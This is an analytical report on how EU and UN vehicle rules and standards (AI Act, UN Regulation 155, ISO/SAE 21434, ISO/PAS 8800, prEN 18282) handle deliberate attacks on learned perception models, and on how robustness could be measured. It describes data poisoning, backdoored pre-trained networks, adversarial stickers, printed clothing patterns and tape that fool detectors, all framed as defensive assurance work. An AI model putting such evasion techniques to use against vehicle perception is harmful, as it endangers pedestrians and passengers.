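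Trade is another reason. A vehicle approval under a UN regulation counts in every country that applies that regulation. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) observed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that AI laws differ so much between countries that they create extra hurdles for products sold in several markets. A company subject to both vehicle regulations and AI laws might also have to document the same camera twice.

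All this assumes that the sector's rules deal with deliberate attacks on learned models. Whether they do depends on the vehicle and on which of several documents its makers follow. Ullrich and colleagues also found that vehicle standards for AI safety lagged behind general AI standards in how they treat data and a system's whole life cycle. This finding is partly out of date, because their survey appeared in November 2024, a few weeks before ISO published its first document on AI safety in road vehicles.

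### Which law governs which vehicle

Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. Products under the laws in Section A must also meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Almost none of the Act applies to products under the laws in Section B. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so older guides to the Act are now wrong about factory vehicles.

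| Vehicle | Main EU law | Section of Annex I | Within the scope of UN Regulation 155 | AI requirements to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bus, lorry | Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 | B | Yes | No fixed date |
| Motorcycle, light quadricycle | Regulation 168/2013 | B | Yes | No fixed date |
| Farm tractor | Regulation 167/2013 | B | No | No fixed date |
| Factory truck, weeding robot | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | B (A until July 2026) | No | By 2 August 2028 |

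Article 2(2) of the amended Act lists the provisions that still apply to Section B products. Article 6(1) classifies some of their AI systems as high-risk, Article 60a lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 amend other laws and contain final provisions. The list omits Article 15, which contains the Act's cybersecurity requirements, so a lane-keeping model can be "high-risk" under the Act without having to meet them, and its maker would gain no presumption of conformity by following prEN 18282.

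For road vehicles, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when writing detailed rules under the vehicle laws. That wording is weak. A recital of the Omnibus states an expectation that the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", which is no firmer.

The rules for machinery are stricter. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the machinery sector has harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards counts as meeting the new machinery requirements they cover. prEN 18282 could therefore have legal effect for a factory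 truck but not for a car.

The amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that the manufacturer should, in principle, no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The level of protection should stay about the same if the Commission copies the requirements faithfully and on time. It may not manage this, since delays in producing standards were among the reasons for postponing the AI Act's own deadlines.

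The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, so it may apply for about 18 months without any requirements written for high-risk AI. It already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A networked factory truck will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes vehicles approved under Regulation 2019/2144.

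Some vehicles are hard to classify. A shuttle that crosses a public road between two hospital buildings is probably a motor vehicle that needs type approval, while one designed only for a closed site may count as machinery. A suitcase-sized delivery robot fits the road vehicle categories poorly and is more likely to be machinery. Developers should settle the classification before they choose a security method, because vehicle law and machinery law involve different authorities.

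### UN Regulation 155 and the cybersecurity management system

UN Regulation 155 is the main security law for road vehicles. The EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply it, and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers it. The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers passenger and goods vehicles, trailers, motorcycles and light quadricycles that have at least one electronic control unit (a small onboard computer). It requires one approval for the manufacturer's organisation and another for each vehicle type.

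To pass the organisational check, the manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system, which is a set of processes and responsibilities for finding, assessing and treating security risks. The system must cover development, production and the period after production ends, until no vehicle of the type is still in use. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles on the road continually and be able to detect attacks from their data and logs. The certificate for the system lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it doesn't.

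For each vehicle type, the manufacturer identifies the critical elements, carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, applies proportionate protection and tests whether it works. The authority checks the documents, and it or its technical service runs sample tests on a vehicle, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated high. This is much more than ETSI's baseline requires, but a risk that the manufacturer underrated is less likely to be tested.

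At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring and confirm that its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the documents supporting the approval, and the authority decides whether to reassess. Retraining a lane detector could be such a change, but the manufacturer has to recognise this before the authority hears of it, and someone who sees retraining only as a way to improve accuracy might not consider security.

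Before an authority grants its first approval, it uploads its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a secure database, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. If they can't agree, a UN working party settles a common interpretation. Without this procedure, a manufacturer could seek approval from the most lenient authority in Europe and then sell everywhere.

### What the regulation's threat list leaves out

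Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including staff who abuse their access to servers and floods of messages on a vehicle's internal network. It lists the mitigation "Systems shall implement security by design to minimize risks" only for the threat of code injected through communication channels. The annex does not mention data poisoning, adversarial examples or any other attack specific to machine learning.

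Some entries come close. Entry 16.3 covers interference with sensors, and entry 32.1 covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The mitigation listed for 16.3 is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, and the one for 32.1 is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Neither helps when someone sticks white tape on a public road to create a false lane, because that requires no access to the vehicle's systems.

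Entry 27.1 is more useful because it concerns hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, which could reasonably include a pre-trained network with a hidden response. Another part of the annex suggests countering manipulated sensor data by comparing data from different sources. This comparison might expose the false lane if the car also has a good map.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the threats listed in Annex 5, and to find another suitable mitigation where the listed one is not sufficient. A carmaker whose steering depends on a learned model is therefore legally required to consider adversarial examples. In practice, every authority considers a named threat, but an unnamed one is considered only if somebody at the manufacturer or the authority knows enough to ask about it. Adding two or three lines to Annex 5 to name such threats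 would be an easy improvement.

### From asset to risk treatment under ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. Most of the industry uses ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The regulation mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. A manufacturer may use another method, but one that can base its case on the standard has much of what it needs to show that its management system works.

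The central part of ISO/SAE 21434 is the threat analysis and risk assessment. An annex works through the example of a headlamp system, which turns the lamps on and off at the driver's request and dips the high beam when it detects an oncoming vehicle.

| Step | Question | Headlamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | What needs protecting, and what harm follows if it loses its integrity, availability or confidentiality? | The message that requests light; if someone falsifies it, the lamps go out at night and the car hits a tree |
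| Threat scenario | How could an asset lose that property? | An attacker sends forged messages |
| Impact rating | How bad is the harm? | Severe, because people could die |
| Attack path analysis | Which actions lead to the threat scenario? | Break into the navigation unit over the mobile network, send messages from it, have the gateway pass them to the lamp controller |
| Attack feasibility rating | How easy is that path? | Medium, let us suppose |
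| Risk value | What do impact and feasibility amount to together? | 4 out of 5 |
| Risk treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk? | Reduce it by making the lamp controller verify who sent each message |

Engineers rate impact separately for safety, money, operation and privacy, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They rate the feasibility of an attack from very low to high. One method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need, and a simpler one considers only how close the attacker has to get.

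The standard leaves companies free to choose how they combine the two ratings. One formula it offers as an example is

R = 1 + I × F,

where the impact I is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 from negligible to severe, and the feasibility F takes the same values from very low to high. For the headlamps, 1 + 2 × 1.5 gives 4. If a very low rating applies to either factor, the product is zero and the risk is 1, the lowest possible value. A fatal attack that engineers consider very hard therefore scores the same as a harmless one. This is defensible for ranking work, but it puts great weight on the feasibility rating, which can change overnight when a researcher publishes a new technique.

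After rating the risk, the engineers choose how to treat it. They could *avoid* it by removing the mobile connection. To *reduce* it, they set a cybersecurity goal and derive requirements for particular components from it. They can also *share* the risk through a contract or insurance, or *retain* it, but they must record why either choice is acceptable. Sharing is a poor answer to a safety risk, because insurance pays for the car but does not protect the person standing behind the tree.

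The example includes the detection of oncoming vehicles, a function that a learned model might well perform today. The attack path above passes through radio links and internal messages, but someone could make the system dip the beam without using either, by holding up a lamp or a printed picture. The method could accommodate such an attack, with the camera image as the asset and the picture as the attack path, but the published pattern would not lead an analyst to it.

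### CASCADE turns the analysis into an argument

ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a cybersecurity case, which is an assurance case about security, but gives little guidance on how to write one. In *CASCADE* (2023), Mazen Mohamad and colleagues developed a method with Swedish vehicle manufacturers, basing its structure on the standard's requirements and the companies' needs. They tried it on the headlamp example.

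The top claim is that the headlamp system is secure, within a stated scope. CASCADE arranges the argument below this claim in blocks. One block holds claims about the whole company, such as that it has a security policy, so that engineers need not argue them again for every product. The *white-hat* block, written from the defender's point of view, lists the assets, why they matter and a security goal for each, for instance that the messages to the lamp controller keep their integrity.

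The *black-hat* block sets out, from the attacker's view, what could defeat each goal. It includes the forged light request as a threat scenario, along with the paths an attacker could take to cause it. The *resolver* block connects each path to its risk rating, the chosen treatment and the resulting requirements. Test results and design documents form the evidence at the bottom.

The case follows the same order as the threat analysis, which a company already needs for its approval, so writing the case takes fairly little extra work. The shared order also makes gaps easy to find. For example, a reviewer can ask why the white-hat block lists the lamp controller's software as an asset when the black-hat block contains no threat to it.

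CASCADE's most distinctive feature is a set of extra claims about the quality of the argument itself. At each level, engineers argue that they have identified everything relevant, such as all the assets, and justify how much confidence the evidence deserves. Adelard's side claims have a similar purpose. Missing an asset is particularly harmful because the argument then also omits everything below it. If nobody lists the training images, the argument will include no threat, attack path or test concerning them.

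Security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer reviewed CASCADE and judged that it suited the company's way of working. Their judgement is encouraging evidence of usability, but it doesn't show that vehicles with a CASCADE argument are harder to attack. A headlamp is also a simple item, and anyone can specify its correct behaviour in a sentence. A learned lane detector has no such specification, so it would be much harder to support the claim that its list of threats is complete.

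### Four safety standards and one attacker

Safety engineers in the vehicle industry have their own documents, which deal with different causes of harm. The table compares them with ISO/SAE 21434, using a lane-keeping system as the example.

| Document | Cause of harm | Example | Deliberate attack on a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | The camera's computer crashes | No, though it asks safety and security teams to communicate |
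| ISO 21448 | A system that works as designed but not well enough | Low sun hides the lane markings | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | The training images contained few worn markings | Not its subject, though some of its tests are relevant |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Weaknesses of a complete automated driving system | The car leaves its lane and has no safe place to stop | Covers cybersecurity in outline, where it affects safety |
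| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on electronics and software | Someone forges a steering message | The method can include it but has no special steps for it |

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", was needed to cover hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera misreading a road in bad light. It also covers foreseeable misuse by a careless driver, but not deliberate attacks, which fall under the security standards.

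Neither standard gives specific guidance on opaque models that depend on their training data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fills this gap. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO 26262 still governs the vehicle function as a whole and all its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 governs the AI system and the models inside it. A conventional program that sharpens the camera image before the model receives it stays under ISO 26262, even though it belongs to the AI system. Engineers also need ISO 21448 for systems with complex sensors.

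Their case study concerns a model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The team surrounded the model with a "safety cage", a monitor much like the one in TIGARS. The cage checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. ISO 26262 is well suited to the monitor. But the monitor has to catch every dangerous failure, and where it can't, safety still depends partly on the model.

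Skoglund and colleagues also fed the model disturbed sensor readings to see how it failed. They note that this technique, which safety engineers call fault injection, is much the same as what security engineers call attack injection. One test rig can serve both teams, but the results are not interchangeable, because an attacker would not choose disturbances at random.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the entire automated driving system, from design to verification and validation. It applies to vehicles that drive themselves under defined conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It is the broadest of the four safety documents and the only one that includes cybersecurity. However, it only outlines the subject and does not explain how to test, for example, a lane detector against road markings meant to mislead it. No document in the table covers deliberate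 attacks on machine-learning components in nearly as much detail as prEN 18282.

### Poisoned data and false lanes in the safety case

One way to fill the gap is to connect the attacks to requirements that safety engineers already have to meet. *Argument of Cybersecurity for Vehicles using AI* (Mizoguchi and Sakurai, 2022), a two-page paper for a Japanese security conference, proposes this approach. It uses UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous products, and takes a lane-keeping system as its example.

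Clause 8.5.3 of UL 4600 requires acceptable data for training and checking a learned model. Clause 8.5.4 requires machine-learning functions to be acceptably robust when their input data vary. Mizoguchi and Sakurai point out that data poisoning undermines the first requirement and that adversarial attacks undermine the second. They therefore want the cybersecurity plan required by clause 10.8 to include scenarios in which an attack during training or operation violates one of these requirements.

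This solution gives the attack a definite place in the safety case. Suppose the case includes the claim that the lane detector's training data was acceptable, and someone discovers that outsiders could edit the labels. That discovery counts against a numbered safety requirement, so the safety team can't dismiss it as a matter for the IT department.

Mizoguchi and Sakurai set model theft aside because it does not attack perception. This is true of the theft itself, but an attacker can use a stolen model to prepare an evasion attack, so theft belongs in the plan as a step on an attack path, in ISO/SAE 21434 terms.

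The feasibility of an attack depends on the system's architecture and on where it operates. A published attack that fools a camera model on its own may achieve little against a car that also checks a map. Analysts therefore have to assess how each reported attack would affect their own design.

The risk rating for an attack that uses white tape on the road depends heavily on how the analyst classifies it. Under the simpler rating method, an attack over a network counts as highly feasible, and one that needs physical access has very low feasibility. If the analyst treats the tape as a physical attack, the example formula gives a risk of 1, no matter how many people the car might kill. If the analyst reasons that the attacker only has to be near the vehicle and never touches it, feasibility is medium and the risk is 4. The method was designed for attacks through a cable or a radio link, and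 guidance in the standard on how to rate attacks that change the view from the windscreen would help.

Opaque models also make safety cases difficult to defend. Safety cases rely on words such as "reasonable" and "acceptable", and it is difficult to argue that a risk is acceptable when nobody can explain why the model behaves as it does. Opacity makes updates difficult to defend too, because a manufacturer has to show that a new version corrects a weakness and has become no worse at anything else. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that adapting a pre-trained model makes all earlier proofs about it obsolete.

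Mizoguchi and Sakurai did not apply their proposal to a real vehicle. They found no common example of a safety argument for AI-based driving and suggested developing argument patterns for different architectures. AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, now provides such patterns for safety, but a developer would have to add the attack scenarios.

### New rules for automated driving

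Vehicle regulators have also adopted the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules.

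Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The EU will probably add it to its own approval rules soon afterwards, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

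Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety management system, a safety case, and a mix of simulation, track and road tests. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. The co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations.

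The EU already has its own procedure for vehicles that need no driver at all, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. As adopted, the regulation covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed hubs, and automated parking. A hospital shuttle on public roads would fit the first category. Regulation 185 is broader because it also covers cars that drive themselves on a motorway and then hand control back to a person.

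The new UN rules cover security, but regulators are still working out the details. In September 2026 the agenda of the UN task force on cybersecurity included a review of the security requirements in the automated driving regulation and amendments to Regulation 155 for remotely operated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. False lane markings, such as tape on the road, would fit this wording poorly because the control unit works as designed. A resulting crash might be reportable as a safety event, but a near miss could easily go unreported as an attack.

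Two papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), deal with AI more directly. Japan wants regulators to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to the driving decision. It is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Investigators would then also struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

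The Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover training data, model development, checking, changes and monitoring in operation, all of which Regulation 155 leaves implicit. Authorities would assess the manufacturer's processes but would not require AI tests for individual products or a new approval for each updated model. A manufacturer could therefore release a corrected lane detector within days of an attack, but it could also release a worse one after only its own checks. The proposal would be safer if updates that change how the vehicle steers or brakes still needed approval.

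## Can the requirements be measured?

To test a vehicle's AI model as well as its developer's processes, a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks but sets no threshold. Similarly, provision 5.2.5-4 recommends that developers evaluate whether outputs let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of a model, but ETSI does not define how much an outsider may learn before the result is unacceptable. By contrast, an assessor can check within minutes whether a developer has published hashes for its model components. In general, the provisions on resistance to attack are harder to check than those on records, although resistance matters more for pedestrian safety.

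According to the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), prEN 18282 is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". The criteria take the goal as given, so somebody has to choose it first. An objective test could confirm that the shuttle's makers have met a goal that is far too weak for a hospital.

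An assurance case begins with a claim about one vehicle in one place, so it supplies a goal. The stop-sign requirement in the AMLAS example, detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, is specific enough to test. But it describes ordinary driving, so a developer still needs a way to measure what happens when someone tries to cause a mistake.

### Robustness around a single picture

The measure with the clearest mathematical definition is pointwise robustness. Let x be a picture, f(x) the label a model gives it, and ε (epsilon) a small distance. The model is robust at x if

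f(y) = f(x) for every picture y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε.

In other words, the classification stays the same for every picture within distance ε of the original. The distance between two pictures, ‖y − x‖, can be defined in several ways. A common definition is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to 0.03, in any combination. Another definition is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. A model can be robust by one definition and not by the other, so a claim of robustness means little without the definition and the value of ε.

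Even if each pixel of a 100-by-100 image could take only three values, the image would have 3 to the power of 10,000 variants, too many to check one by one. Researchers therefore either search for a variant that changes the label or try to prove that none exists. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof because a better search might find such a variant.

The TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues describe three early proof methods. The first was demonstrated on a network with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, the small calculating units between input and output. The second handled six layers and hundreds of neurons, but it assumed that only some neurons matter for each input, and a strong attacker could violate that assumption. The third, Reluplex, could also prove more general properties. Its developers applied it to a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose correct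 behaviour engineers had already specified in a large lookup table. The notes appeared in 2020, so the size limits are dated. Proofs still need a specification, however, and pedestrian detection has no equivalent table listing every picture that contains a pedestrian.

Robustness also does not require the model's output to be correct. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) observes that a classifier that labels everything "dog" is perfectly robust. A shuttle's detector that never reported a pedestrian would also be robust, but useless. The paper therefore uses a stricter property, astuteness, which compares the model's output with the true label.

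### What the testing standards assess

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 is a technical report with background on existing assessment methods. Part 2 contains a methodology, and its full title refers to formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, examined the series for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in autonomous vehicles, drones and 5G equipment. They selected Parts 1 and 2 for detailed study out of an initial 886 standards from five committees. In their account, Part 1 establishes common terms and concepts, and Part 2 turns them into ways of assessing how a network behaves when its input is disturbed or hostile. Laboratories that follow the series should at least use "robust" in the same sense.

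GuardAI plans to use the series to develop its own evaluation criteria, which suggests that the two parts contain no ready-made limits for a vehicle. The review also lists the European edition of Part 1 as non-harmonised and optional for the AI Act, so using it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

ETSI's technical report TR 104 066, on security testing of machine-learning components, addresses attacks more directly. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, it covers how to generate test cases, "oracles" for determining whether the component passed each one, and when to stop testing. For the shuttle, a test case might be a picture of someone in a patterned coat, and the oracle would record a failure if the detector missed the person. The developers might stop after trying 50 patterns at three distances.

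This procedure produces a list of passes and failures, but the developers still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. Allowing none would probably exclude every large detector. The report concentrates on the component and does not cover its integration with the rest of the system, so a team could follow it without learning whether the shuttle stops.

### From one picture to a street

Bloomfield and colleagues rejected pointwise robustness as evidence that an autonomous vehicle is safe. Their simplest reason is that nobody can predict all future inputs. Proofs for 10,000 test pictures cover only a small neighbourhood around each one, and a new picture of a patient wrapped in a foil blanket will probably fall outside all of them.

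The distance ε is also a poor substitute for human judgement. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original even if one looks identical to it and the other looks obviously different. If the shuttle's camera moves slightly, pixels along the edges of a striped shirt may change from black to white. This is the maximum possible difference under the largest-change definition, but a person would see the same shirt.

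Their most damaging objection is that research on pointwise robustness usually assumes an attacker who must alter a picture so subtly that no human notices. An attacker on a street doesn't have to be subtle and could cover a stop sign. Similarly, a visitor to the hospital can wear a coat with a loud print without anyone objecting. The print changes many pixels by far more than 0.03, so the detector could miss the visitor even though every proof about it is still true.

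The notes conclude that there is no evident "claim for which pointwise robustness can provide support". This goes slightly too far. A proof could support a narrow claim, for example that camera noise below a certain level does not change the result for a particular set of pictures. It could also help a developer compare two versions of a detector. But neither use comes close to showing that the shuttle stops for pedestrians even if someone tries to deceive its camera, and an assurance case would need other evidence to support that claim.

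Bloomfield and colleagues expected better results for the parts of a vehicle that plan its movements, because engineers can specify more of what a planner should do. For example, a tool could try to prove the rule "Never accelerate when an obstacle is within 6 metres". The proof would assume that the vehicle has detected the obstacle, which still depends on the camera.

### When the model fails and when the vehicle fails

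Experiments with real attacks avoid some of these difficulties because they show directly whether a printed pattern works. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers on adversarial attacks and defences published up to May 2025. It cites stickers on traffic signs and printed patches as evidence that attacks work in the physical world and can carry over from one kind of model to another. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the shuttle's exact detector.

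In their review, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that perception errors usually spread to the vehicle's planning and control software, which relies on the camera model's output, usually with little human oversight, and may amplify the errors. They consider the danger greater in designs that go directly from camera images to driving actions. They also point to Tesla's decision to leave out radar and laser scanners, which removes one way of detecting camera errors.

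This argument is based on how vehicles are built and does not give the probability that a fooled camera leads to a crash. Only 79 of the 237 papers concern autonomous systems specifically, and most of the others deal with image models in general. Of the 79, 19 propose, test or survey attacks. According to the review, static tests of perception rarely reveal the weaknesses of a complete system.

An attack's success rate against a model can be misleading even when the experiment was careful. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of camera frames. The shuttle approaches at 15 kilometres an hour from 15 metres away, takes ten frames a second and has to detect the person at least 5 metres ahead to stop, so it has about 24 frames in which to detect them. If each frame were an independent chance and a single detection triggered the brakes, the shuttle would miss the person in all 24 frames only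 about 8% of the time.

Now suppose the pattern works at every distance down to 1.5 metres but no closer. The detector again misses the person in 90% of the frames, but the shuttle hits them on every approach. Reporting only "90% success" would leave out the collisions, which matter most. The result also depends on whether the attacker had a copy of the model, whether the test used edited images or a printed object, and whether a second sensor was running.

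Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a score for comparing defences and apply it to 30 of them, half from general vision research and half from work on autonomous systems. The score rates whether a defence runs in real time, adapts to new threats, is interpretable and uses resources efficiently. A vehicle maker would want to know all this before choosing a defence. But the score does not directly measure how many collisions a defence prevents, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

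### A probability for a traffic-sign detector

In an older line of work, researchers try to estimate a failure probability for a learned component, as engineers do for brakes and valves. Dong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model misclassifies its next input. Their method combines the model's robustness to small changes in individual images with an operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in actual use.

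The method first divides all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is meant to be so small that everything inside it has the same true label, which relies on the observation that pictures of different things are normally some minimum distance apart. The team then estimates how often the vehicle will meet inputs from each cell and what share of them the model gets wrong. The overall failure probability λ is the weighted sum

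λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of a mistake there. Real photographs would produce far too many cells to check, so the team samples some of them and calculates how uncertain the result is.

This estimate can rank models differently from an ordinary test. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, a normally trained model had a test error of 8.5% and an estimated failure probability of 31.5%. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed pictures, raised the test error to 16.3% but cut the estimated failure probability to 9.7%. The estimate is higher than the test error for the normally trained model because it also counts mistakes on slightly altered pictures.

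The ground vehicle case study used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. The team trained one YOLOv3 detector each way, using the same data. The table shows each detector's average precision on test pictures, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed signs and false detections.

| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
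| Park | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Cross | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| One way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Mean | 0.988 | 0.801 |

This time the defence greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable overall if it reduces ordinary accuracy too much. The loss was also uneven, which the mean does not show. The detector recognised the cross sign almost as well as before but became very poor at recognising the one-way sign. A company that reported only resistance to disturbed pictures could have presented this as an improvement.

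The estimated probability applies to classification, not to the robot's driving. In the accompanying safety argument, the team left open the claims about locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them. It also left security undeveloped, so the study is better evidence about accidental errors than about attacks.

### An attacker who chooses the input

The calculation assumes that the available data represent the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they may not, for instance because developers often collect equal numbers of examples of each kind of object, however often it appears on the road. They suggest giving some data more weight, adding simulated pictures or updating the profile while the vehicle is in use. These remedies could work for changes such as a snowy winter or a new hospital uniform.

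An attacker causes a different problem because they search for an input that works. The invented figures below show the effect on the shuttle.

| Person the shuttle meets | Share of encounters | Share missed | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, daylight | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Ordinary clothes, dusk | 4.99% | 1% | 0.050% |
| One rare printed pattern | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |
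| All encounters | 100% | | 0.154% |

The shuttle fails to detect about one person in 650, and the pattern is too rare to affect that figure much. Once someone discovers the pattern and wears it on purpose, the shuttle has a 90% chance of failing to detect that person, even though the detector has not changed. Monitoring might eventually show that the pattern had become more common, but probably only after several people had worn it, and the attacker could then look for another.

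The same thing can happen inside a single cell, where the method assumes that all inputs are equally likely. For one handwritten digit, the team estimated that the model would misclassify about 6 in every 10¹⁹ nearby pictures. Random dirt on a camera would practically never produce one of these, but an attacker searches for them deliberately, and a formal verification tool could not rule them out in the same neighbourhood.

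Dong and colleagues defend their use of averages by arguing that every practical application accepts some risk, so the proportion of bad inputs matters more than whether a single one exists. They are right about fog, worn signs and most other accidental causes. But security against an attacker depends on the worst input the attacker can find and present to the camera.

Multiplying the chance that somebody attacks by the chance that the attack succeeds does not make the calculation work, because attacks have no stable frequency. How often they happen depends on motives and on whether someone has published a working pattern. The chance of success can be measured for a particular kind of attacker. For example, the shuttle's makers could report that three specialists with a copy of the detector spent 20 days on the task and found no wearable pattern that stopped the vehicle from braking. ISO/SAE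 21434 already rates attacks by factors like these. Such a result is limited and will go out of date, but another team can try to repeat it.

### Whether a baseline needs numbers

ETSI could reply that a common baseline should not set a pass mark, because the right number depends on how the system is used. Engineers' methods for deriving such numbers support this reply. Dong and colleagues start with the tolerable risk for the whole system, which might be based on human performance or on a principle in French railway law that a new system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, and work out how often each component can be allowed to fail.

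Suppose the hospital tolerates one collision in a million encounters, and the shuttle has a laser scanner that misses one person in 1,000. If the scanner and the camera's detector fail independently, the detector can also be allowed to miss one person in 1,000, because the two rates multiply to one in a million. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 randomly chosen encounters without a miss. Without the scanner, the detector could be allowed to miss only one person in a million, and the developers would need about 3 million such encounters. ETSI could not know which rate applied without knowing the vehicle. The multiplication would also be invalid if an attacker could defeat both sensors at once.

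Numerical requirements also become outdated. A pass mark based on 50 known patterns loses much of its value once developers have trained their detectors on those patterns. In the Jackal results, a fixed mark for resistance alone could have rewarded a detector that was much worse at reading signs. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) places its examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures in an informative annex, which seems a sensible place for details that will need frequent revision. The annex also has a section on how threats evolve.

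These are good reasons for a baseline to omit a pass mark, but not to omit measurement. A standard could require each developer to report the attacks it tried, what the attackers knew, how often the complete system failed, and which version it tested. The AI Act already takes this approach to accuracy. With these reports, a hospital could compare two shuttles and ask why one had never been tested against an attacker who had a copy of its detector.

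Publishing every detail would help attackers, so developers might give the full results only to operators and assessors. The work would also be excessive for many chatbots, but limiting the reporting duty to systems that can injure people would avoid most of it. Such a duty would be considerably better than ETSI's recommendation to share test findings, which does not specify what the findings should contain.

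### Evidence that would settle the question

In a useful trial, two laboratories would test the same detectors, all fitted to the same model of shuttle. Both would apply the same criteria and make the same assumptions about what the attacker knows. If they disagreed about which detectors passed, the criteria would not be objective enough for a standard. The laboratories would also have to measure how well each detector recognises ordinary pedestrians, so that a detector could not pass by gaining resistance to attack at the expense of normal accuracy.

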